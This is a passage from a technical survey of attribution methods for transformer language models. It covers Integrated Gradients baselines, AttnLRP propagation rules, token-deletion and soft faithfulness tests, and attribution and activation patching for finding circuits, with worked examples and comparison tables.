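The scores add up to 0, but the output is 0.85. In theory, the scores from Integrated Gradients with a zero reference have the right total, because software adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. But with a constant of 0.000001 inside the root, the output reaches 0.85 within the first hundredth of the line from zero to (3, 4). A sum over 50 evenly spaced points starts two hundredths of the way along, so it misses practically all of the rise. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified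 attention heads and normalization as the main causes of unreliable gradient explanations in Transformers.

### What counts as a neutral text

A reference of zeros is the easiest to compute, but no token has an embedding of zeros. A padding token, which software uses to fill short texts up to a common length, is at least in the vocabulary. But training normally masks out padding, so a model's response to a text made of padding may be arbitrary. A mask token is a better choice for models trained to fill in masked words, but most text generators are trained without one.

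The reference can instead be a changed prompt. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) studies how a model chooses between "are" and "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", using "The key on the cabinet" as the reference. This reference is a natural sentence, and the comparison isolates grammatical number. But it is of little use for scoring the words, because four of the five are the same in both sentences. Their differences from the reference are zero, so "keys" receives all the credit. Changed prompts are more useful for explaining what happens inside the model, where the activations at later words also differ.

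The same sentence can be changed in several ways to create a reference. For sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "Tom" with a third name, which makes the first two names about equally likely as the next token. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, swap the two names' roles, so that "Tom" becomes the right answer. If the lead of "Anna" is 3 in the original prompt, 0 with the third name and −3 after the swap, complete scores must add up to 3 with the first reference and 6 with the second. The swapped prompt is a counterfactual reference, like the scan of places used to explain a decision for faces, rather than a neutral one.

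### LRP rules for attention

The first uses of LRP on transformers covered only part of the model. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to rank attention heads but did not propagate relevance back to the input tokens. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of the approach in *XAI for Transformers* had rules for the attention blocks but did not redistribute relevance through the MLPs.

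Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, supplied rules for the remaining operations. They split the relevance of a product equally among its factors, which is also the Shapley value with a zero reference. Suppose that an attention head gives two tokens weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and that their values are 4 and −4. Its output is

0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 3 − 1 = 2

If this output has a relevance of 2, the methods divide it as follows:

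| Method | Weight 1 | Value 1 | Weight 2 | Value 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Weights treated as constants | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The last row is the approach of *XAI for Transformers*, which assigns no relevance to the queries and keys that determined which tokens the head attended to. The choice between the last two rows therefore affects which tokens receive relevance, but both methods conserve relevance, so conservation can't be used to choose between them. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, even count the model's trained weights as factors, which leaves half of the relevance at each matrix multiplication with the weights.

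For softmax, Achtibat and colleagues use a Taylor expansion at the actual input. An attention score xᵢ with the weight sᵢ receives

xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · ΣR)

where Rᵢ is the relevance of the weight and ΣR is the total over all the weights. Scores of 1.1 and 0 produce the weights 0.75 and 0.25 in the example. Their relevances are 1.5 and −0.5, which total 1, so the scores receive 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75) = 0.82 and 0. The hidden bias of softmax absorbs the other 0.18. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because forcing the bias's share onto the scores can make the calculation unstable. The rule has another oddity. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the relevances become 1.57 and −0.75.

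The same expansion would be useless for normalization because the bias would absorb nearly all the relevance, judging by the scores of 0.54 and −0.54. AttnLRP instead treats the divisor as a constant and passes relevance through unchanged. The first entry then gets the full 0.85 and the second gets 0, so the explanation omits the second entry's effect on the divisor. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from deep Taylor decomposition with a reference of zero. Given the objections to that theory, the rule's performance in tests supports it better than the derivation does.

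AttnLRP also ignores the positional encoding, which represents word order. *Revisiting LRP* points out that this omission, shared by existing LRP methods for transformers, violates conservation and loses the relevance of a token's position. AttnLRP is still in use, however. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses it to measure how much a model relies on an image rather than on the accompanying text.

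### Which tokens mattered

Achtibat and colleagues measured the area between two removal curves, a test that Lee and Millan Arias later applied to DynamicLRP, but they replaced tokens instead of parts of an image. Jantsch and colleagues measured the probability of the correct next token twice, first with the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens set to zero and then with only the embeddings of all the other tokens set to zero, and subtracted the first probability from the second. Higher scores are better in both tests, but the scales are not comparable.

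| Method | Film reviews, Llama 2 | Wikipedia, Llama 2 | Facts, Llama 3.1 | Questions, Llama 3.1 | Film reviews, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | not tested | not tested | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Backward decomposition | 2.50 | 10.93 | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

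The last row is AttnLRP for Llama 2 and Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) for Llama 3.1. LTP starts from the vector that the model uses to compute the chosen token's logit, carries it back through the layers, and multiplies the result by each token's embedding. It uses AttnLRP's softmax rule and, by default, divides products in the same proportions as AttnLRP. The two winning methods are therefore closely related, and each came first in a test run by its own designers. Jantsch and colleagues did not include AttnLRP in their comparison.

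Gradient × input does much worse here than in the brain-decoding benchmark. Jantsch and colleagues also used zeros as replacements, so the replacement alone can't explain the difference. Normalization is a more likely cause. Jantsch and colleagues measured the normalized gap between the summed scores and the logit. For gradient × input it was 1.01, roughly what would result if the scores summed to nearly zero. LTP came closer to completeness, with a gap of 0.73, but still fell far short.

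Averaging the attention weights from the last position is much simpler than Integrated Gradients and also beat it on all three Llama 3.1 tasks, scoring 19.21, 72.40 and 11.53. Attention weights are the same whichever token one explains, so they cannot show why the model preferred "Anna" to "Tom". They can still be used to find the passage that contains an answer, which is most of what the question task requires.

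No family keeps its apparent lead under a soft test, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its score instead of deleting the top tokens outright. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that existing soft tests are flawed because they keep more text for some methods than for others. On film reviews, these tests kept 80 words on average with random scores, but 18 to 21 with DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient. Random scores then did better than Integrated Gradients on the test of whether the kept words suffice (0.132 against 0.089) because the model received more of the text.

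Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a single power, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04 keep an average of 0.84 words out of three. Taking square roots gives 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which keep an average of 1.4 words without changing the ranking. They repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and average the results.

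One study compared nine sets of scores on two models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and five datasets. In the corrected test of whether the kept words suffice, the plain gradient, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients averaged between 0.500 and 0.505 on one model and between 0.458 and 0.467 on the other. Random scores averaged 0.427 and 0.365, respectively. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text.

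This contradicts the large gaps in the deletion tests, where the plain gradient performed close to random and Integrated Gradients did far better. The soft test depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, and it needs scores between 0 and 1, so a method can't use negative scores to mark evidence against the chosen token. This restriction may remove much of the difference between sensitivity and contribution. Huang and Chan's comparison also includes no version of LRP, so it doesn't directly challenge the lead of backward decomposition.

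Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average on both models in the corrected test that removes the high-scoring words. But on one model, its lead depends entirely on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, whose values are several times larger than those of the other datasets. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and plain attention 0.57. On the other model, gradient × input, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients were no better than random scores.

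### Attribution to components inside the model

Researchers who study how a language model works often want to know which attention heads or MLPs produced an answer. AttnLRP gives these components relevance scores as a by-product of its backward pass. Researchers can test a component directly with activation patching, in which they run the model on the original prompt, replace the component's activation with its activation for a changed prompt, and measure the change in the output. This is occlusion inside the network. It needs a separate run for every component, and GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, already has 32,491 connections between components.

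Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If a component's activation is a for the original prompt and a′ for the changed one, the estimated effect of patching it is

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where L is the output under study, usually a difference between two logits. As Hanna and colleagues point out, this is practically gradient × input with a reference. It needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, and it has the familiar weakness of assigning no effect to a component whose gradient is zero at the original prompt.

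Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five points on the line between the two prompts' embeddings. It also works where attribution patching cannot, such as when L is the divergence between the model's original and patched predictions. This divergence is at its minimum of zero at the original prompt, so its gradient there is zero for every component.

RelP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with the coefficient by which LRP multiplies an activation to obtain its relevance. In the linear layers it uses LRP-0, which gives the same result as the gradient, and it adds no special rule for attention. The improvement must therefore come from the rules for normalization, activation functions and gated units. For example, the activation function GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, has an output of −0.17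 at an input of −0.75, but its slope there is very close to zero, so almost no gradient passes back through it. LRP instead uses the ratio of output to input, which is 0.23.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how well each method's estimates correlate with the effects of activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Anna and Tom. Each cell shows the correlation for attribution patching first and RelP second.

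| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP does better in almost every comparison, with the largest margin on the MLPs and the smallest on attention. Its correlations are lowest for Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models in the study, so it is uncertain how well RelP would work on models many times larger.

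Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG and attribution patching on six tasks with GPT-2 Small. EAP-IG's estimates correlated with activation patching's results at above 0.8 on all six, and attribution patching's correlation was always lower. Attribution patching came closer to activation patching's ranking of all the connections, but most connections have almost no effect, so their order is largely noise. EAP-IG agreed better with activation patching on the few dozen connections that matter most.

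A high correlation does not guarantee that the scores will select the right components. Hanna and colleagues used the scores to choose a circuit, a small set of connections meant to reproduce the model's behaviour when all the others carry activations from the changed prompt. For subject-verb agreement, the circuits from attribution patching reproduced none of the behaviour until they contained 1,000 connections, because they left out an essential link from the embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP-IG included. For sentences with two names, both methods levelled off at about 60 per cent of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by activation patching exceeded 80 per cent.

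Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with Integrated Gradients on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model. The circuits they found with the two methods were about equally faithful, though RelP's were better when the components were single neurons. On this evidence, RelP's main advantage is speed, because it needs one backward pass while Integrated Gradients needed ten steps.

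### When a circuit outperforms the model

Jantsch and colleagues also ranked all the attention heads and MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 and set them to zero in that order. On factual statements, LTP scored 123.5, attribution patching 81.4 and the plain gradient 27.3. On sentences with two names, LTP scored 86.9 and attribution patching 84.4, but ranking attention heads by the size of their activations did better than both, scoring 92.9.

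Hanna and colleagues cite a warning that replacing a component's output with zeros can break a model even when the component is unimportant. Jantsch and colleagues therefore compared LTP with activation patching for 1,024 attention heads on 200 sentences. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was only 0.39 over all the heads but 0.905 among those with a real effect. EAP-IG showed the same pattern.

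A score above 100 means that the selected components gave the right token a higher probability than the complete model did. This happens when the selection leaves out components that lower this probability, so the selection does not faithfully reproduce the model.

The same issue affects the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) leads its official ranking with 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a score for each component through training. At each step, it randomly chooses how many components to keep, blends the activations of the rest with those from a changed prompt, and adjusts the scores so that the model still prefers the original answer. Arora and colleagues prove that a single training step gives, on average, a form of Integrated Gradients. Further training can correct errors that a fixed formula would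 keep.

A circuit that matched the model perfectly at every size would score about 1 on this benchmark. A score of 5.6 means that the right answer's lead is on average more than five times as large in the circuits as in the model. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise the measure because it has no upper limit and gives most weight to large circuits. They propose a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the right answer still leads in a circuit's output and gives small circuits more weight. On compactness, Integrated Gradients comes close to the learned scores or beats them, depending on the type of component. Drawing small numbers of components more often during training puts the learned scores ahead again, but they then do somewhat worse on the original measure.

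AttnLRP, Expected Gradients and activation patching produced rankings similar to the learned ranking. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads almost the same way and differed mainly on the MLPs, where attribution patching also failed in the study of RelP. Unlike the three families of methods, the learned scores rank components only over a whole dataset, so they can't show which ones mattered for a single sentence.
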